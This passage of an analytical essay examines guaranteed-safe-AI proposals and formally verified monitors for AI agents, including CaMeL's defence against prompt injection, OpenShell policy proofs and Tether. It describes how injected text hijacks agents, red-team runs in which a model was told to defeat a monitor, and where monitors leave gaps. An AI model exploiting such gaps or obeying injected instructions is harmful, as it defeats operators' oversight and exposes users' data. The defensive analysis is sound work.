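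In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior. They bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and the second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small but don't prove it. Their guarantee is also relative to the posterior, and they state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

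### Evidence about language models

Researchers could test whether a language model agent approximates the robot in the off-switch game by describing the payoffs to it and varying the human's error rate. With the payoffs in the first example, the agent should stop asking when q passes 3/7, and this threshold should move when the payoffs change. An agent trained to ask every time would fail this test, and although it might still be safe, the theorem would not be the reason. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an AI should ask for human oversight, but it doesn't test the theorem because its framework doesn't rely on uncertainty about what the human wants.

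Further evidence on whether language models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained-only models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the rule. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in their context. It also concluded that current models could already make complex updates with suitable tools, so a guardrail might work better if it had the model call a program to do the calculation.

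*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with a version of Claude and with GPT-4o, an old model. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty in the other hypothesis, unless its prior was zero. Yet only 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors were 95% or higher, so roughly a quarter of its answers seem to conflict with its own likelihoods. The zero likelihoods matter more for safety than this inconsistency, because a model that assigns zero probability to evidence that is merely unlikely can rule out the truth after a single observation.

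Choices that look Bayesian don't show that a model computes beliefs and expected utilities, since many different beliefs lead to the same choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore examines and intervenes on the model's internal representations to test separately for beliefs, a policy based on them, and the final choice. Theory doesn't show that models do this computation either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a well-known proof that sequence predictors can perform Bayesian inference applies to a particular kind of synthetic data, not to arbitrary prompts.

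A model could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still give no weight to the truth, as the observer of the fair coin does. Researchers would also have to compare the model's predicted chances of harm with how often harm occurs, especially in situations unlike those it has learned from. If harm occurs half the time when the model predicts a 30% chance, its theories are inadequate, however consistently it updates them. Good agreement would support the model's predictions only in the kinds of situation tested.

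## Guaranteed safe AI and the world model it needs

The Bayesian guardrail is one design within a larger research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the programme and its architecture in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI to show that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They argue that testing alone can't show this, and propose instead to prove that an AI's behaviour is acceptable according to a world model.

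### World model, specification and verifier

The architecture has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect.

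The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker one is a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows, although an operator may not know how far the current estimate is from its final value. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier can't check this requirement, because it can only analyze the effects that the model includes.

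They grade the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked, regardless of how feasible it is. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
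| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

An approach at level 5 for world models uses no world model, because its specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a proof from a level 9 verifier about a simulator at world-model level 1 would be reliable only as a statement about the simulator.

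Specifications get harder to write as the AI's task becomes more open-ended. To formalise "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot, engineers would need a world model that predicts what each user will do with the advice. They could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but an AI optimising for that may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

### A car that must be able to stop

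Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how the parts would work for a self-driving car. The specification is a set of rules ranked by priority, with a shorter set for a backup controller. The world model covers the car's components, other road users, the streets and the weather. Experts write some of it, and software learns the rest from data. During the drive, monitors check that conditions match the model's assumptions. If they don't, the backup controller takes over, using a world model that assumes less.

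Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the rule is that the car must stop before reaching a pedestrian standing in its path. According to the world model, the car drives at no more than 10 metres per second, its sensors detect the pedestrian from at least 20 metres away, the brakes engage within half a second, and they slow the car by at least 5 m/s². The verifier calculates the longest stopping distance that these limits allow:

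10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 15 metres

So in the model, the car always stops with at least 5 metres to spare. The proof needed only a range that includes every braking force the real brakes can produce, not the exact force or a probability for each value. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a conservative over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of model particularly for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. The verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour the model allows, much as a robust control theorem covers a whole set of plants.

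A model that includes more possibilities allows the AI to do less. On ice, for example, the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s², and the stopping distance would be 55 metres. If engineers extended the range to include ice, the car could never drive faster than 5.8 m/s, even on a dry road.

The alternative is to let a monitor detect ice and hand control to a backup that drives at 5.8 m/s. But if the monitor's first sign of ice is weak braking with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car will still be travelling at 8.4 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. The monitor therefore needs an earlier signal, such as a thermometer reading or an occasional light test of the brakes.

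### Measurements the proof depends on

Before the proof applies to a real car, engineers have to measure each limit in the world model. They need the braking force with worn tyres on every surface the car may meet, the longest delay before the brakes engage, and the distance at which the sensors detect pedestrians in rain, at night and behind parked vans. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the proved limit on collisions rises from zero to one in 10,000 encounters. Engineers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than this. They also have to measure how quickly the monitor reacts and test the backup in the conditions that would trigger it.

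Any remaining error in the world model compounds over a long run, as an agent's own mistakes do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. They also suggest verifying the AI for a limited period and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the lower bound on the overall probability is the same for ten periods of 1,000 steps as for one of 10,000, unless the checks in between find errors in the model.

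The value of ε also depends on what the AI does. Suppose a world model is right about 99 of 100 routes but wrongly rates the last one as both safe and fastest. A planner looking for the fastest safe route will choose that one every time. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and conclude that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. A model can also keep all the information it needs to complete a task but lose track of a hazard, such as an obstacle that has gone out of view. Engineers should therefore measure errors on the plans the AI chooses, including those it chooses under unusual conditions.

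### Guarantees from the laws of physics

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro had already made a stronger proposal. They argue that provable safety is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems as formal systems. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2023) summarises their plan. Developers first build trustworthy AIs that search for proofs, and specify the safety properties they want. They then train powerful neural networks, translate what the networks have learned into more transparent software, and use the proof-searching AIs to prove that this software has those properties. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the aim is to make harm physically impossible, however intelligent the AI is.

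The proofs would extend to the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, each sensor, memory device and processor would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these components.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which requires less. It accepts limits on probabilities, allows the neural network to stay, and treats guaranteed safety as one part of a portfolio that includes testing. It also accepts that other approaches might produce quantitative guarantees. It calls world models derived from physics "very ambitious" and warns of the immense computation they would need. The early applications it suggests are much more modest, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted region and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

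### Biology and missing data

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This is a good answer about fundamental laws, but nobody can calculate from those laws how a new virus will affect a person.

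The two sides disagree most about the example of DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that approves a DNA sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease. A direct approach would simulate a virus in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

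Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body's initial state. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring these facts from observations and allowing for the uncertainty.

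Supporters of the approach reply that a model can be imprecise as long as it is true. For example, a screening system could check whether any protein encoded by a viral sequence might help the virus enter a human cell, and reject the sequence unless it can rule this out. This avoids having to predict illness or simulate a whole body, but it narrows the guarantee from "harmless" to "unable to enter human cells". The system would reject some useful gene therapies, and it could approve the sequence of a crop virus or of a toxin that acts on the outside of cells. It would also have to predict how proteins interact without missing a dangerous case.

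A simpler reply is to have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and to prove only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove this, and it would stop an AI from ordering a known pathogen. But the theorem would guarantee only that the machine follows the list, and the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

For misinformation, neither reply works well. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it in the wrong context, so a model would have to predict who will see it and what they will believe. Supporters accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. They expect it to work best in areas that scientists understand well and where individual choices average out, such as electricity grids. This concession matters for language model agents because they also receive and produce free text. A proof might still cover particular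 actions, such as payments, if the conditions for a safe payment are simple enough to formalise.

### Two general defences

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require good predictions. They reason that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. This argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. A dangerous AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

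Their other defence is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can challenge a written assumption more easily than one implicit in training data, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI suggest that an AI could prove that a bridge design follows the engineering rules. The proof would cover the design, but people could trust the bridge itself because engineers have measured the materials and watched many earlier bridges stand. Nobody has a comparable record for rules meant to keep AI agents safe, and,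 unlike the forces on a bridge, an attacker or an optimising AI might search for weaknesses.

### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers who build a world model still have to convince people that the model matches reality, so they haven't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds recommends spending the time on threat modelling instead, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or wouldn't. The talk also argues that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools.

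In the main proposal, the verifier checks the AI's outputs against a separate world model and never analyses the network, so the point about size is correct but doesn't affect the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can be much simpler than the AI that acts in it. For example, the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The main objection is harder to answer. Supporters reply that moving the problem into a world model helps, because experts can audit a world model but can't audit assumptions hidden in a network. How much the proof adds depends on the application. In the car example, threat modelling would identify ice, slow brakes and poor visibility, and the proof shows that no combination within the stated limits causes a collision. With four limits, an engineer can check this by hand. With hundreds of interacting limits, as in an electricity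 grid, a list of threats wouldn't reveal the dangerous combinations, but a proof could. If the main danger is missing from the list, however, a tighter proof would barely reduce the total risk under Ord and colleagues' formula, which supports Hatfield-Dodds.

Critics have also asked why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks whether they are met. Supporters suggest verifying only that each action leaves the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover, so the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead. This works for a car, which can slow down and stop, but it doesn't help when an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, because no backup controller can get the file back.

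An AI with many acceptable plans could also choose one whose harmful side effects the world model omits. A delivery agent that may make ten stops in any order has 3.6 million routes to choose from. Supporters suggest accepting a plan only with a proof that no other plan meets the specification, so the AI can only give the one acceptable plan or decline. But most practical tasks have more than one acceptable plan.

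Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software will compete with general AI, and points out that a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and passing each answer straight to a robot. Supporters answer that DNA synthesisers, data centres and other critical equipment should reject any request that comes without a proof. That would work, but only if the owners of nearly all such equipment adopted the rule.

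### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple set up the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

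In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would have developed the machine learning the approach needs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

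It then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and prioritised cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This supports the doubts about adoption, because someone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

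Critics also predicted that AI would become good enough to help with these guarantees only when it was too late. For proofs and software, the help came sooner than ARIA had planned for. But this doesn't show that AI can help in time with models of physical systems, which also need measurements. ARIA's stated reasons for choosing cybersecurity were urgency and faster feedback, not a failure to model physical systems. Still, the choice postpones the hardest test of the approach, because a program's code describes its behaviour far more exactly than any model describes a virus or a street.

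ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many of which use category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to design languages for world models. By September 2026, ARIA had marked several as closed, while others were still active, including Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford on certifying AI agents. ARIA was also accepting proposals for cybersecurity work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

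The work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. A team called SAILS is studying how AI could improve pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising applications, which it is now working with companies to build and test. To prove a limit on the risk of a medicine shortage, the team would need data on demand, spoilage and delivery delays, including delays during rare events such as port closures.

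The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's thesis leaves some of the critics' questions open, including how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine they bought. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but Ammann writes that existing methods of this kind need further work before they suit the programme's purposes.

### Learning a world model and its error

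*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents should learn a simplified model of their surroundings together with an estimate of its abstraction error, which measures how far the model's predictions differ from what really happens. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments, but it cites earlier work in which researchers learned models with a measurable error.

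Its example is an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or robots. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance of a collision during a 200-step delivery. If each step's transition probabilities are wrong by at most ε in total variation, the prediction is wrong by at most 200ε. An error of 0.01% per step raises the proved limit on collision risk from 0.1% to 2.1%. To keep the limit at 0.2%, the error per step has to be below one in 200,000.

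An average error isn't enough, because the agent may go where it has little data. In Delgrange's example, an agent that trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data don't include the forklifts that use it. If the agent has taken the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift, the 95% upper bound on the chance of meeting one is still 14%, even if the trips were independent. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the agent has more data. Collecting the data is risky, so the first trips should take place under supervision or when no workers are around.

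Delgrange would also keep checking the specification as the agent learns. If traffic changes and the safety margin falls too low, the verifier can reject an update to the agent's behaviour or request more data. One version keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts an update only if it is an improvement in all of them. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments. Delgrange also says that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored everything, neither of which is true while the agent is still learning.

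For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a new world model as a program. If a warehouse corridor is blocked, for example, the language model revises the specification and the program, and a verifier checks one against the other. But the verifier doesn't compare the program with the actual warehouse. If the language model leaves out the forklifts, the program can still pass every check, and if the language model also relaxes the collision rule, a dangerous plan can pass too. People should therefore fix the safety rules in advance, and the agent should test the new program's predictions on supervised trips before relying on it.

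## Proofs about the software around the model

Safety rules that people fix in advance are easier to enforce when an agent can act only through software. A program placed between the language model and its tools can check each proposed action against a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do, and refuse any action that breaks it. A theorem about such a program covers every output the model could produce, so it doesn't need a theory of how the model behaves. The gate that keeps an agent from restoring an expired phone line is a simple example. James Anderson described the general idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and called the program a reference monitor. The monitor had to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely.

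### CaMeL

An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text an attacker wrote to make the model follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that limits the damage even when injected text changes a model's output.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the file he asked for in our last meeting." CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never receives the meeting notes. The planning model writes a short program that finds the notes, has a separate, quarantined model extract Bob's address and the name of the file from them, then fetches the file and sends it. The quarantined model can't call any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this design as an instance of the "Dual LLM" pattern.

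The planning model writes the program before the notes are opened, so nothing in the notes can add a step to it. But the notes still supply the address, and a wrong address would send the file to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits this information. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. If the policy allows files to go only to people who already have access to them, the interpreter refuses to send this file to anyone else, whatever address the quarantined model extracted.

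A sandbox, which restricts the resources a program can use, doesn't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email at all, an agent can send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended system. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than defences that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request.

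Some tasks fail because of the design itself. If a user writes "do what this email asks", the plan depends on the email, which the planning model can't read. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may stop reading approval requests if they get too many.

CaMeL's guarantees don't cover attacks that affect neither the agent's actions nor where its data go, such as injected text that makes the assistant give the user a false summary of an email. The guarantees also depend on the user's own request being trustworthy, and they don't rule out every indirect leak, such as information that someone could infer from how long a program runs.

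The argument that CaMeL is secure is based on its design and depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because even the restricted version has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### A permission question as a formula

Policies can also contain mistakes, especially when they change often. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and checks their network requests against a policy. An agent that reaches a limit can propose a change, but the user has final approval. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces a way to analyse such changes with formal logic. Amazon's cloud division had earlier applied formal logic to its customers' permissions.

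An invented example shows the method. A request has four parts: the program that sends it, the host that receives it, a method (GET to read or POST to write) and a path on the host. An agent proposes this rule:

allowed = (program is curl) and (host is the code server) and (method is GET, or method is POST and path starts with /team/)

The operator has set a boundary that the agent may write only to the reports folder:

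boundary = (method is GET) or (path starts with /team/reports/)

The question is whether the rule allows anything outside the boundary. As a formula, this is

allowed and not boundary

A solver then searches for a program, host, method and path that make the formula true. Here it can return a POST request from curl to /team/billing on the code server. A reviewer can see at once from this counterexample what is wrong with the proposal. If the agent narrows the rule to POST requests under /team/reports/, the formula requires the path both to start with /team/reports/ and not to start with it. No path can do both, so there is no counterexample.

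"No counterexample" is therefore a much stronger result than "we tried many requests and found no problem". It covers all of the roughly 10³¹ possible paths of 20 lower-case letters and digits. Such proofs are also useful when an AI agent writes the policy. The policy may pass the existing tests but fail on other inputs, according to Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announced a similar tool for another policy language. Interactions between rules are also easy to miss. For example, *Policy Prover*, the documentation page for a third-party tool that analyses sandbox policies, mentions a read-only folder that another setting makes writable.

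However, the result covers only permissions. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes the prover as checking whether "modeled permissions" stay within boundaries that the operator defines. In the example, the solver isn't given the contents of a POST request, so it can't check whether a report includes confidential data. The operator could also have set the wrong boundary, and the prover would still correctly confirm that the policy respects it.

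The translation into logic can also be wrong. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle encoding mistakes can silently make the analysis incorrect, and that testing rarely catches them. Torlak's framework produces analyses for Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and proofs in the proof assistant Lean that the translation is correct. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar. One reason Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* is that policy comparison is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows more than another. Raman also says that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, which can refer to earlier actions.

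Whether a request is harmful can depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, uploading a status report is fine until the agent copies a confidential customer list into it. A policy applied to each request separately has to allow the upload both before and after the copying, or forbid it in both cases.

### What Tether's proofs cover

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that type commands into a terminal. Such an agent can run a script whose effects nobody can reliably predict from the command, and the theorem of Franco and Gershenson rules out a general method for predicting them. Tether instead runs the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, holds back its network requests, and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system.

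A component called Isolate translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine then checks the actions. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The engine gives every file a confidentiality label of Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. When the agent copies the customer list into the report, the report's label changes from Public to Sensitive, so a rule against uploading sensitive files then blocks uploading the report. The agent's context also has a label, which rises to match the most confidential data the agent has read.

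Sistla and colleagues proved two groups of results in Lean. One group holds for the engine under any policy. Adding a permissive rule can't cancel an existing rule's denial, no rule can override a policy that the operator has marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the recorded state unchanged.

The other group consists of seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in the experiments. One is that secret data never enter the agent's context if the context starts with none. The proof for the context's label is short. Only two kinds of action can raise this label, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and each sets it to the higher of its old value and the label of the new data. The policy permits both only when the new data are labelled Sensitive or lower. A context that starts at Sensitive or lower therefore stays there after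 one permitted action, and by the same argument after every later one. The result holds for runs of any length, with no error rate that builds up from step to step.

A language model helped to write the proofs. Lean still verified them, but people have to check that each theorem expresses what they meant.

In their threat model, Sistla and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the whole policy and controls the agent completely, either as a malicious user or through prompt injection, and can make it issue any command. But they assume the attacker can't alter or bypass the monitor, and they exclude attacks on the operating system's kernel and escapes from the sandbox.

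### The part that was only tested

All of these theorems are about abstract actions. No proof covers Isolate, which produces these actions from the system calls. If Isolate missed a copy, the engine would apply its rules correctly to an incorrect record. The trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold in use, therefore includes Isolate, the kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

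Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate in two ways. First, a program generated random sequences of file operations whose correct abstract actions were known, carried them out with randomly chosen commands, and compared the engine's decisions and labels with the correct ones. Second, they instructed a language model to defeat the monitor on ten tasks in a simple artificial environment. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the faults they found.

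These faults were in a system whose policy engine had machine-checked proofs, which shows how much depends on the rest of the trusted base. The absence of successes in the final round is also weak evidence. If each of the ten tasks counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and the researchers had used the earlier rounds to decide what to repair.

They also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands, with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

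| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which it could trace and interpret every action. The benchmarks contain only 85 harmful side tasks between them, so many of the 344 attacks had the same goals and were not independent trials. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so it may block more harmless runs in a company whose tasks were not used to refine it.

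The table leaves out many runs. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious, which no formal monitor can make. Another 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases, whose inner workings Tether doesn't model. Tether can intercept these runs by forbidding such operations altogether, but they don't report how many harmless runs this stricter policy would block.

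### From the proof to the running agent

CaMeL, OpenShell and Tether all depend on four premises that their theorems or design arguments can't establish.

These proofs assume that every action passes through the checker. NVIDIA says this holds in OpenShell, and Tether blocks some ways of moving data that its tracing can't follow. But the assumption has to hold for the whole installation. If a company puts a checker in front of an agent's email tool and also gives the agent a browser logged in to the same mailbox, the proof doesn't cover what the agent does with email through the browser.

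The recorded state must match the real one. Tether's labels start from a list that people write, and in the benchmark policy a file that matches no entry counts as public and trusted. The theorem about secret data therefore covers only data that someone has labelled secret. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether reduces later errors by treating the second as containing data from the first, even if the program copied nothing.

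These proofs prevent harm only if the trusted base works and the policy forbids the harmful actions. Verified programs have failed in use because of faults in unverified parts, and even a perfect trusted base can enforce only the policy it is given.

### An email that the policy permits

Suppose a company lets an agent send email only to colleagues. A checker compares every recipient with the staff directory and blocks the email if any recipient isn't listed. It is easy to prove that no email passes the checker unless all its recipients are in the directory, and the proof still holds if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it.

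The agent now emails the finance director that last quarter's sales were £4.1 million, but the figure in the ledger is £1.4 million. The checker sends the email because the director is a colleague, and the director repeats the figure to investors. The company wanted its agent to do no harm by email, but the proof still holds because the policy only limits who receives the emails.

With labels like CaMeL's, the company could adopt a stricter policy that requires every figure in an email to come directly from the ledger. This would block invented figures, but not a figure from the wrong quarter or a true figure in a misleading sentence. A still stricter policy could permit only a fixed template, in which software fills in the quarter and the matching amount. The proof would then guarantee that the figure is accurate, as long as the ledger is right. But the agent could no longer explain why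 sales fell, which may be the reason the company wanted an agent to write the email.

Similarly, a policy can prevent a programming agent from changing system files or uploading secrets, but not from making a harmful change to a file it has permission to edit, because the harm depends on what the code means. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model that classifies such content. The guarantee would then depend once again on a model's behaviour, in this case how often the classifier is right.

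### What the guarantee costs

The theorems about drift, Markov chains, votes and test samples are meant to describe or predict behaviour. They can in principle cover broad properties, such as how often an agent's answers are correct, but they need premises about the agent that are hard to confirm and may become false after an update. A proof about a policy engine needs no such premises and holds for an attacker's choices as well as the model's usual ones, but it covers only properties that engineers can define using the actions and data the software records.

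Sistla and colleagues point out that a monitor like theirs, which watches one run at a time, can stop a forbidden action but can't ensure that the agent ever finishes its task. An agent that does nothing satisfies all seven of Tether's properties. Such a monitor also can't guarantee that secret data have no influence on what an outsider sees, because that would require comparing runs with different secrets.

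The agent also loses some freedom. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator may well want to stop. In another 17, the agent ran a command such as a search through every file on the computer. Tether recorded the secret files as read and blocked what followed, whether or not the agent used their contents.

If attacks are as rare as one run in 10,000, a false alarm rate of 4.7% means Tether would block about 470 harmless runs for each attack. Asking the user instead of blocking would let some of those runs continue, but a user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the harmful one too.

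Behavioural monitors also have drawbacks of this kind. For example, ProbGuard's strictest setting halted most household runs. But Tether's operator can rule out certain actions entirely if the premises hold, while ProbGuard's operator can only make an unsafe outcome less likely.

If a company replaces its model, the proofs about the checker remain valid, but the company would have to measure again how much the checker interferes with useful work. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, and Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, but both figures depend on what particular models tried to do. A new model that searches more widely through the computer's files could trigger far more false alarms under the same policy.

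## Verified programs and protocols that failed outside their premises

Early versions of Tether let attacks through even though Lean had checked the proofs about its policy engine. Other systems with correct proofs have failed for similar reasons, some after years of use.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point in a procedure called the four-way handshake. Each side contributes a random number, and both combine these numbers with a secret they already share to compute a new session key. The phone then encrypts its traffic with that key.

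*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists two earlier security proofs. One, which Vanhoef dates to 2005, showed that the session key stays secret, and the other showed that the encryption protocol is secure. In over a decade, nobody had published an attack on the handshake other than guessing the password.

The encryption is secure only if the phone never uses the same nonce, here a packet counter, twice with the same key. The phone computes a stream of digits from the key and the nonce and adds it to the message. If the stream digit is 7 and the addition drops the tens, a message digit of 3 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 0 and the 2, and knows that the phone used the same stream for both, can tell that the original digits differed by 2. If the phone uses a new stream each time, the eavesdropper learns nothing from the difference.

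The model behind the first proof did not represent installation, the step in which the phone starts using the key and initializes the packet counter. Wireless messages often get lost, so the access point may resend the third message. Many devices responded by reinstalling the key they were already using, which reset the counter and caused nonces to repeat. The key was still secret, as the first theorem guarantees, but the repeated nonces violated the premise of the second theorem. The plant model in the Rohrs counterexample also omitted part of the real system's behavior.

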